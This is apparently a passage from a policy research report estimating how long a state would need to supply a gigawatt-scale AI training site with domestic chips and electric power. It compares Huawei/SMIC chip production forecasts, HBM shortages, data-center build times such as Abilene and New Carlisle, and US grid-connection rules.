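Chip design is the easiest part. More than a dozen companies design AI accelerators, and Google designed its first TPU and put it in its data centers in 15 months, though that chip could only run trained models, not train them. Most designers depend on software from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

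The chip's software takes much longer to mature. Nvidia released CUDA, the software most AI developers use, in 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

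| Input | Firms able to supply it at the leading edge | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1 | 23 years (ASML) |
| Processor factory | 3 | 4.5–5 years for a new factory; 22 years for SMIC to reach 7 nm |
| HBM | 3 | 10 years to first small batches (CXMT) |
| Advanced packaging | About 5 | About 4 years for a new plant |
| Chip design | More than a dozen | 15 months at best |
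| Software | 2 or 3 | 8 years and still behind (Huawei) |

A state could work on all six items at once, so the total time is closer to that of the longest item than to the sum. If it buys its lithography machines from ASML, the longest item is high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From announcement to volume production

TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker, can build quickly at home. It broke ground on its first 5-nanometre factory in Taiwan in January 2018 and was producing in volume by the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Factories elsewhere have taken about twice as long.

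| Factory | Announced | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory (4 nm) | May 2020 | Late 2024 | 4.5 years |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona (about 2 nm) | March 2021 | October 2025 | 4.5 years |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory (3 nm) | December 2022 | Planned for late 2027 | About 5 years |
| Rapidus, Japan (2 nm) | November 2022 | Planned by March 2028 | About 5 years |

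TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024, then delayed it to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It flew in technicians from Taiwan and started slightly before the revised date. In October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from the site, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In January 2026 TSMC said that it had finished the building for its second factory there and would spend the year installing machines.

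Rapidus is the best example of a state starting almost from nothing. The Japanese government and eight large Japanese companies backed the new firm in 2022, and IBM licensed its 2-nanometre process to it. Construction began in Hokkaido in September 2023. The pilot line started in April 2025 and produced its first working test transistors that July. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion). Rapidus has not yet made chips in volume, and yields usually start low, so its 2027 date is the least certain in the table. Unlike a state under export controls, it could also buy EUV machines from ASML and send its engineers to train at IBM.

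### SMIC makes enough processors

China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC makes its best chips with DUV. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's leading process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Vera Rubin. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one through 2030.

Making large chips this way is also wasteful. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) without a defect shrinks exponentially as the dies get bigger:

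yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor and calculates that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield 12%. The same formula gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller.

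Even with yields like these, SMIC can make enough processors. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s with two dies each. Half a million chips would take about 20,000 wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. At the 2026 rate, the chips would take ten days of output, or a month if the true yield were a third as high.

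### Memory is the bottleneck

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks abroad before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the last month before the controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT is not yet ready to replace it. Citing a late-October Reuters report, Popa (2026) writes in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of the year. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

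The shortage affects which chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 2026 chips, 750,000, are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory from CXMT. This makes them suitable for processing users' prompts but poor for training. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, and 80,000 are 950DTs (the version for memory-heavy work) with smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 chips, also 950DTs, use Chinese HBM.

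Those 240,000 chips need nearly a million working stacks. Given what Reuters and Downing reported this autumn, that looks optimistic for 2026.

### Huawei's output and its roadmap

Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 add up to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that year, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the error band. The model site needs 0.9 million H100e, about Huawei's entire output for the year.

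A 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. On paper it is also slower at this than its predecessor, the 910C, although it has more memory bandwidth. Huawei plans to release a new chip every year and to roughly double performance in each of the next two generations. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original date, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

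Launching the Ascend 960 earlier would help less than it seems to, because under Huawei's published plans it would have twice the computing power of the 950DT but also twice the memory. Each gigabyte of scarce HBM would therefore support about the same amount of computing. Epoch AI expects no Ascend to approach Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024, until the 970 in late 2028. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in an Ascend for the first time in 2030, which would raise density without better lithography. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser chips in 2028.

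Huawei competes better on large systems than on individual chips. It already sells a system that links 384 chips in a single fast network and says its next will link 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Linking more chips partly makes up for weak ones, but distant chips in the larger system have to share connections, and nobody has published results from a frontier training run on one.

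### Why the estimates differ

Forecasts of Huawei's output for the same year differ by a factor of more than fifteen. The table converts them all to H100e, counting each 910C as 0.76 and each 950 as 0.5. The shares for Patel and colleagues use Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's output.

| Forecast | Year | Output (million H100e) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 0.2 | 1% |
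| Patel and colleagues, HBM for every processor | 2026 | 3.8 | 17% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 0.9 | Under 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 1.0 | 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2027 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Just under 1 | 1% |
| Epoch AI, ten times as much HBM from smuggling | 2028 | 11 | 11% |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues made two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 chip production, assuming the same chip and the same factories but different supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips without foreign HBM, and more than five million with enough HBM for every processor.

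*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, varied the number of chips directly. Its median case assumed one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its aggressive case doubled both. The aggressive case also assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time and four times what the US Commerce Department expected. Epoch AI now puts 2025 production at 800,000, so those earlier estimates were far too low. But many of the chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from Korea, which Huawei cannot count on getting again.

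Pessimists and optimists therefore disagree less about Huawei than about how much memory CXMT can make and how much can be smuggled in. Epoch AI considers its smuggling case implausible because it would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in a year. Huawei is more likely to get the extra memory from higher Chinese HBM production. If China's memory makers reached two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. This is about the most optimistic quantified case, and it assumes considerably more wafers than the 1.4 million a month that some analysts expect.

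Comparisons with Nvidia can also mislead, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast that Huawei could multiply its production and still lose share. A government that wants one site needs to know how many chips it can get. Even under the pessimistic forecasts, China would have about enough for one site by 2028.

### Machines to make the machines

SMIC's factories run largely on foreign equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that its chipmakers bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so it can keep making chips for years, but it may struggle to add capacity if ASML stops selling to it.

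Chinese toolmakers are much weaker in lithography than in other steps, such as etching. In July 2026 a state-backed Shanghai company began making immersion DUV lithography machines (The Information, *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). It plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (TrendForce, *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026), while ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

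The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce. The AI Futures Project expects factories to use China's machines to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The dates differ partly because the second forecast is for a later milestone. The AI Futures Project judged that China's best DUV machine in 2025 was about where ASML's were in 2007. ASML took another eight to eleven years to reach 7 nanometres. At the same pace, China would get there between 2033 and 2036.

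China might go faster, since it knows which approaches worked, it has hired former ASML engineers, and its government is willing to pay. But its chipmakers have so far avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's.

EUV machines are much further off. A prototype that China completed in early 2025 produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by late that year. UBS thinks a usable machine is unlikely within a decade, and the AI Futures Project's estimates range from 2037 to 2044. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex promises to commercialise its EUV light source, which is only one part of the machine, in three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

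### Horinger, the nearest thing to a level 5 site

Epoch AI has followed the construction of Huawei's Horinger campus in satellite images. Colour smears on the cooling fans show that they are spinning, and one image shows cars parked outside a finished building.

| Date | What happened | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
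| June 2025 | First building running | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building running | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building running | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Fourth building running | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Fifth building running | 351 | 141,000 |

The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts. Several American campuses reached a gigawatt in less time. Epoch AI finds that Horinger's buildings take about two years from the start of the shell to running at nearly full capacity. An unconfirmed report describes a second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings.

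Horinger has only about a twentieth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and it uses far more electricity for the computing it does:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power per H100e (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Horinger, fifth building (planned) | 135 | 37,000 | 3.6 |

Horinger needs two and a half times as much power per H100e. The planned fifth building does even worse, because Epoch AI expects it to hold Ascend 950DTs, which do less 8-bit arithmetic than the 910Cs they replace. The comparison is a little unfair to the 950DTs, which have other advantages, including more memory bandwidth. For the 910C, the real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100, while Epoch AI counts it as 76%.

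Such a site would need an extra 1.4 gigawatts to match one gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs, or about 12 terawatt-hours a year at full load. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost around $0.7 billion a year, which is affordable for a $30 billion project, and China has plenty of power. But the site would also need two and a half times the substations, cooling and backup generators, all of which take time to build.

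Horinger also depends more on foreign chipmakers than it appears to. Epoch AI thinks the site uses 910Bs and 910Cs, and a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The fifth building, with 950DTs, could be the first there to run mostly on processors and memory from Chinese factories.

### How many years level 5 adds

China could fill a site with its own chips this decade. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. If the government took all of them, it could match the model site by the end of that year. If it took half, it would probably have enough during 2029. The chips would arrive two to three years after a decision in December 2026, while an ordinary buyer would wait 16 to 23 months for Nvidia's. Level 5 therefore adds as much as a year and a half for China, and the site would be much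 larger and use much more power.

China could fill a one-gigawatt site sooner if it accepted less computing. About 430,000 Ascend 950DTs would use a gigawatt of facility power but provide only around 210,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Blackwell GPUs would provide with the same power.

If level 5 requires the lithography machines to be Chinese too, the wait is much longer. By the AI Futures Project's dates, the wait would end in the mid-2030s, seven to ten years from now, and the chips would still be no better than 7 nanometres. If UBS is right about the machines, the wait could end soon after 2030.

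The United States has most of the supply chain for AI chips, but not yet in one place. TSMC's Arizona factory makes suitable processors, Amkor's packaging plant should open in 2028, and Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho memory factory in 2027, with American-made high-bandwidth memory to follow. American factories could probably supply a whole site around 2029, a year or so later than buying from the usual supply chain. The government owns about a tenth of Intel but none of the factories above, so it would also have to take control of them or at least their output.

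South Korea may be the next closest to making the chips at home. Samsung makes advanced processors and HBM and packages them itself, and the start-up Rebellions has designed an accelerator around Samsung's process and memory. The country could perhaps make enough chips to fill a site this decade if Samsung gave up other customers' orders, though the software would be a weak point. Taiwan has the best chip factories in the world, but its own companies do not make HBM in volume. Japan's prospects depend on whether Rapidus keeps to its schedule, and on HBM from Micron's factory in Hiroshima.

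No other state can reach level 5 this decade. Germany's new TSMC factory in Dresden and India's first large chip factory will both make much older kinds of chips. A country that started in December 2026 with a licensed process and ASML's machines, and moved as fast as Rapidus, would make its first processors in volume in late 2031. Its first accelerators would run in 2032 if it bought the HBM abroad, or in about 2036 if it had to develop HBM as CXMT did.

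## Power: grid connection, on-site plants and equipment queues

An ordinary buyer could have a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia chips running 16 to 23 months after signing, as long as the halls have electricity by then. In many places, arranging a gigawatt of electricity takes longer.

### Why a gigawatt is hard to deliver to one place

A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. National grids carry far more, but they spread it over thousands of substations, and a typical local substation handles tens of megawatts. To supply a gigawatt to one site, a utility needs spare generating capacity and spare capacity on every line and transformer between the power stations and the site.

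Long-distance lines carry three-phase current, which follows this formula:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

At 345 kilovolts, a common voltage for transmission lines in the United States, a gigawatt needs about 1,700 amperes, which one heavy line can carry. But grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single line, so the site needs at least two. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a site that uses 300-megawatt transformers to lower the voltage to 13.2 kilovolts. A gigawatt would take four of them, plus a fifth in case one fails. At 13.2 kilovolts, a gigawatt needs almost 44,000 amperes, so the site has to divide the current among at least fifteen 3,000-ampere breakers.

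Grid operators also assess whether they can supply a new customer during the hour of highest demand in the year, when they have the least spare capacity. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found the existing US system could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut back for about 0.25% of the year. Most of the difficulty is therefore in a few hours, so many of the faster ways to get power involve a promise to switch off during them.

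The times below run from the decision to build. They are rough, and the rest of the section explains where they come from.

| Route | Time to one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Grid connection where lines and substations have room | 1.5–3 years |
| Grid connection that needs major new transmission | 5–10 years |
| Small gas turbines or engines on site | 2–3 years |
| Large gas turbines on site | 5–8 years |
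| Solar panels and batteries on site | 2 years or more |
| Existing power plant | 1–4 years |
| New nuclear reactor | 6–11 years |

### A new grid connection

A developer first applies to the utility or regional grid operator, stating the load's size, location and connection date. Engineers model the grid with the new load attached, look for lines that would overload, and list the construction work needed. The developer signs an agreement and usually pays part of the cost. The utility then gets permits, buys equipment and builds, and both sides test the connection before the site draws full power.

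The grid connection study takes so long mainly because of the queue. Applications have been cheap, so developers have applied for sites they may never build. When a project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies of projects behind it.

Work on the grid takes longer still. New transmission lines in the United States have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), largely because each state along the route has to approve them.

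Total lead time depends on the location. Song and colleagues list ten years in Tokyo and Amsterdam, seven in Frankfurt, London and Virginia, five in Atlanta, four in Singapore, three in Sydney, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. Building the data center itself takes 18 to 36 months. A government that can build anywhere in its territory could avoid these crowded data center markets, but most of the projects behind the figures were much smaller than a gigawatt.

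### Equipment queues

A site with an approved connection still needs the hardware. These are the lead times in the 2026 literature:

| Equipment | Lead time (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 48–84 | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Large gas turbines | 60–84 | Crosier and colleagues |
| Small gas turbines (under about 40 MW) | 18–24 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 | Ghosh and colleagues |
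| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| High-voltage disconnect switches | 10–18 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Substation steel | 3–12 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Medium-voltage breakers | 4–6 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Batteries with inverters | 9–15 | Ghosh and colleagues |

The turbine figures come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026).

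A government that orders all the parts for a substation new should expect it to take three to four years. Large transformers usually take the longest to arrive, and their lead times roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Some sites open much faster, presumably because the utility or cloud company ordered transformers years ahead or had some in stock. A government without such a stock could buy transformers from a utility, though the utility would then be short of spares.

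### Gas turbines and engines on site

A government can avoid the grid queue by building its own power plant next to the data center. The most efficient kind, the combined-cycle plant, uses large turbines and captures their exhaust heat to make more electricity. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a turbine arrives after 36 months and that 30% of the 42 months of construction has to wait for it, for a total of about four years. They call 36 months conservative because it is the fastest delivery any manufacturer has reported. Buyers are now being quoted four to seven years, and on the same assumptions about construction, the plant would take five to eight years.

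Developers who need power quickly buy small turbines derived from jet engines, or piston engines like those in ships. The turbines produce about 30 to 40 megawatts each, and crews can have some models running within a day to a month of delivery. Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining six turbines with twenty gas-fired piston engines for 340 megawatts. Three such sets would supply a gigawatt, not counting spares.

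Several of the Stargate campuses for OpenAI use this approach. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage has ordered more than 670 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. This demand has lengthened the queue for small machines too, so a government that orders a gigawatt of them now may wait longer than the 18 to 24 months in the table.

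The plant also needs fuel and permits. At 40% efficiency, a one-gigawatt plant burns between five and six million cubic metres of gas a day, so it needs a pipeline. Cleanview, which tracks American energy and data center projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that New Mexico's land office blocked the pipeline for Project Jupiter in March 2026, and that New Jersey officials have repeatedly held up an air permit for a plant at a data center that the cloud company Nebius is building for Microsoft.

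### Abilene and New Carlisle

Stargate Abilene and Amazon's New Carlisle campus started at about the same time. Crusoe, which built Abilene for OpenAI, chose an on-site gas plant, while Amazon used the grid.

| Date | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies to build a 360 MW gas plant; Texas approves it in six days | |
| September 2024 | Work starts on the first two buildings | Construction starts around this time |
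| December 2024 | Crusoe orders 10 small gas turbines | |
| June 2025 | Crusoe orders 19 more, for over a gigawatt in all | First 500 MW finished |
| September 2025 | First two buildings running | |
| March 2026 | About 0.2 GW running | Passes 1 GW |
| June 2026 | Third and fourth buildings still not running, three months late | |
| November 2026 | All eight buildings running | |

The two early buildings at Abilene took 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but the rest of the campus progressed more slowly. Power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus at only 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, supplied by its own gas plant and the grid, with 1.2 gigawatts due at the end of the year. The one-gigawatt grid substation did not look complete until July, so the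 later buildings may have been waiting partly for the grid connection, even though the gas plant was meant to make it less urgent.

New Carlisle took about 18 months to reach a gigawatt, while Abilene took about 26 months.

Abilene also cost more. Cleanview estimates that a typical data center costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without its chips. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the company's sites at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. That is more than twice what one of Amazon's partners plans to spend on a grid-connected site in Texas. A site with its own plant recovers some of the difference later by buying less electricity.

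Amazon's example doesn't show that the grid is usually faster, because the company built where the utility could supply a gigawatt quickly. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

### What a month of delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues calculated when getting power sooner is worth a higher price. They modelled sites across the continental United States, each with 100,000 H100 GPUs and needing about 131 megawatts. For each location they compared a grid connection, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. One kind distributes alternating current (AC), while the other keeps the electricity as direct current (DC), which panels and batteries produce and chips use. The hourly simulations included local weather and battery wear, and each design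 had to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

The authors then added the cost of waiting to the cost of electricity:

adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of building and running + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The value of lost computing is the GPU-hours that pass during construction multiplied by $2.40, the hourly rent for an H100. The calculation discounts future costs and electricity at 7% a year.

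Without the added term, the grid is usually cheapest. With it, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, because the model assumes that solar takes 24 months to build, gas four years and the grid between two and a half and five. If gas takes three years, it is cheapest in 35% of locations, solar in 56% and the grid in 9%. DC designs cost 18% less than AC ones on average. The cost of solar depends much more on the worst five-day spell of weather than on total yearly sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but solar electricity costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and $0.61 in California.

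These results depend on the build times, some of which are doubtful. The grid figures come from the queue for new power stations, since comparable data for large users is scarce. The gas figures assume a three-year wait for turbines, but Ghosh and colleagues expect small ones in half to two-thirds of that time, so gas should probably cover more of the map. Solar is also harder at gigawatt scale. A site that averages 800 megawatts would need about 3,200 megawatts of panels if they produce a quarter of their rated output, before adding any for cloudy weeks. At the paper's 4.17 acres per megawatt, those panels would take up about 13,000 acres (54 square kilometres), fifteen times the area of the Abilene site.

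The method can still give a rough price for delay at the model site. Renting out 0.9 million H100e at $2.40 an hour each would bring in about $1.6 billion a month. At that rate, Abilene's extra $8 billion to $10 billion would have been worth paying if it had brought the whole site online five or six months sooner. A government does not rent out its chips, so it would have to decide what a month is worth. The study's median break-even was $1.61 per GPU-hour, and a government that values early computing at less than that should generally wait for the grid.

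### Starting off-grid and connecting later

Ghosh and colleagues describe a site built in three phases. In the first, which takes about 24 months, the site runs on small gas turbines or engines and batteries. This equipment runs at 13.2 or 34.5 kilovolts, so the builders do not need the large transformers yet. They use open-air breakers because metal-enclosed ones take longer to arrive. By about month 36, the main transformer and high-voltage breakers are in place and tested. The grid connection follows between months 48 and 60, when the site can retire some of the gas plant and use the freed breakers to feed more buildings. The remaining turbines and batteries become backup.

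In the paper's detailed electrical simulations of the design, gas turbines and batteries kept an off-grid data center stable, and the site could separate from the grid during a disturbance and reconnect afterwards. Nobody has yet built a whole gigawatt this way. The 36-month phase is also optimistic, because the paper gives 36 months as the shortest lead time for transformers and up to 57 months for high-voltage breakers.

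### Training loads swing

An ordinary data center runs many unrelated jobs, whose swings in power use cancel out. In training, thousands of GPUs do the same step at the same time, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress, so power use drops and recovers within milliseconds. If a network fault delays the exchange, the GPUs can sit idle for several seconds. When a run ends, most of the load can disappear at once.

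Newkirk and colleagues note that an eight-GPU server's power draw can swing by thousands of watts in milliseconds. If all the servers at a site with 350,000 GPUs swung by three kilowatts at once, the site's draw would swing by about 130 megawatts. ATC, a transmission company in the US Midwest, limits rapid oscillations to 25 megawatts.

Grid operators also limit how fast a large customer may change its load from minute to minute. The limit is 10 megawatts a minute in Alberta, 20 at Southern Company in the US Southeast, and 50 to 60 in Finland and Denmark. If a training run ended and the site's demand dropped from 1,000 megawatts to 300, Southern Company's limit would require the load on the grid to fall gradually over 35 minutes. Batteries could smooth the drop by absorbing 700 megawatts at first and gradually less, about 200 megawatt-hours in all. The site's operators can also keep the GPUs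 busy with meaningless calculations, which needs no new equipment but wastes electricity.

On-site gas plants handle these swings poorly because a turbine can change its output by only 10% to 15% a minute, too slowly to offset a swing that lasts milliseconds. Lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second. Supercapacitors and superconducting magnets are even faster, but Ghosh and colleagues give them lead times of 36 to 60 months and leave them out of their design. Their design relies instead on a feature of recent Nvidia systems that limits how fast the GPUs change their power use, along with capacitors or small batteries in the racks.

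Most battery inverters, the devices that turn DC into AC, are grid-following, which means they synchronize with an existing AC supply. An off-grid site has no such supply, so some of its inverters must be grid-forming, able to set the voltage and frequency themselves.

A large site can also harm the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power within seconds of a transmission line fault, and the grid operator had to cut generation quickly to match the drop in demand. Many grid codes now require large users to stay connected through brief faults.

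### Existing power plants and new reactors

A working power plant already has fuel, staff and transmission lines. A state that owns one could build the data center next door and connect the two directly. The connection could take a year or two if the state has transformers in stock, but would probably take three or four if it has to order them.

Other customers would then lose the plant's electricity, which matters where power is already short. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability target in its latest auction for future generating capacity, according to Power Magazine. Losing a gigawatt plant would widen that gap by about 15%. Amazon ran into this difficulty at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It bought the data center campus beside the plant in March 2024, and that November federal regulators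 rejected a plan to increase the plant's direct supply to the campus. In June 2025 the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1.9 gigawatts through the grid instead, reaching the full amount by 2032.

Restarting a closed reactor takes about three years. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. The owner hopes to have it running in 2027. Few countries have a closed reactor in good enough condition to restart.

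New reactors are the slowest route. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, and the project cost more than $30 billion. The first unit at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates took almost nine years. China usually takes five to seven years, not counting approval. Small reactors might be quicker one day, but Ontario began building its first, a 300-megawatt unit, in 2025 and does not expect it to run before the end of 2030.

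### What a government can do that a company cannot

Governments own sites that once used very large amounts of electricity. The US Department of Energy's former uranium enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Piketon, Ohio, each drew two gigawatts or more at their peak, and some of the power lines remain. Projects on federal land are also exempt from most state and local zoning, which Anthropic names as one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. In France, the state-owned utility EDF offered data center developers four of its sites in 2025, with a combined two gigawatts of grid connections.

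Piketon also suggests how quickly a determined government can get power plants built. The Atomic Energy Commission needed about two gigawatts there in 1952. That October, a group of private utilities formed a company, signed a contract with the commission, and built two coal plants with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts. Both were producing power in 1955. The project predated modern environmental review, and turbine makers did not then have a seven-year queue.

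A government that owns a utility can decide what the utility invests in. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that generates and transmits power for about ten million people in seven states. It can take land for power lines and does not need state utility commissions to approve its projects. Its record peak demand is about 35 gigawatts, so a gigawatt site would add about 3% to that. TVA still buys its turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers as other buyers.

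Governments also write the connection rules. Since January 2026 the Netherlands has ranked applicants by social importance, with housing, hospitals, schools and national defence first. A state training site could be classed as defence. For the United States, Anthropic proposes that the Department of Energy become a partner in new transmission lines, which would avoid lengthy state reviews. It also proposes that the government require utilities to connect sites it needs for national security. Anthropic would gain from faster connections, but these powers exist in current law. The federal government can also order power plants to keep running in an emergency.

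### US federal rules in December 2026

The rules for connecting large electricity users in the United States are changing, and most of the new ones are not yet in force. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to speed up these connections. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their current rules or propose better ones. In its order to PJM, one of the six, FERC suggested that the rules should cover new sites of 50 megawatts or more. The orders themselves changed no rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act.

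All six grid operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November. PJM wants to study a large user together with the power plants that will serve it, in a single 12-month process that would take about half the current time. Customers could start on a temporary or partly interruptible service, but they would have to cut their demand within five minutes when PJM asks. Failing to do so once would suspend the service for 120 days, and failing twice would end it, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter. A training site could accept those terms if it had batteries or generators to keep it running while it saved its work.

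The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, already has a faster route. According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), SPP decides on a connection within 90 days and can supply interruptible power for up to seven years while it builds the upgrades. Under SPP's new proposal, automatic power cuts would begin when the wholesale price reached $25 per megawatt-hour. Crosier and colleagues use $30 as the average price in neighbouring Texas, so a site on interruptible service might lose power in many ordinary hours.

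FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so a decision would be due in mid-January 2027, but approval is not certain. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large users that had not brought new generation with them, because the plan intruded on state powers and looked discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

FERC has approved a faster grid-connection process for power plants in PJM. It is open each year to ten projects of at least 250 megawatts that can be running within three years, and PJM aims to sign a connection agreement within ten months. A government could use this process for a new plant beside its site.

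The orders do not bind utilities outside the six regions, such as TVA and most of those in the Southeast, and FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid. In any region, faster studies shorten only part of the wait. If a 12-month study ends with an order for new transformers, they take another three to four years to arrive.

### China's additions, and a gigawatt on smaller grids

China connected more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen in the United States, according to Anthropic. China added even more in 2025. About 360 gigawatts of the 2024 total was solar and wind, which produce far less than their rated output, so the new plants' combined output probably averaged around 90 gigawatts. A rough calculation for the United States gives an average output of about 12 gigawatts. A gigawatt site would use about 1% of a year's new supply in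 China and 8% in the United States.

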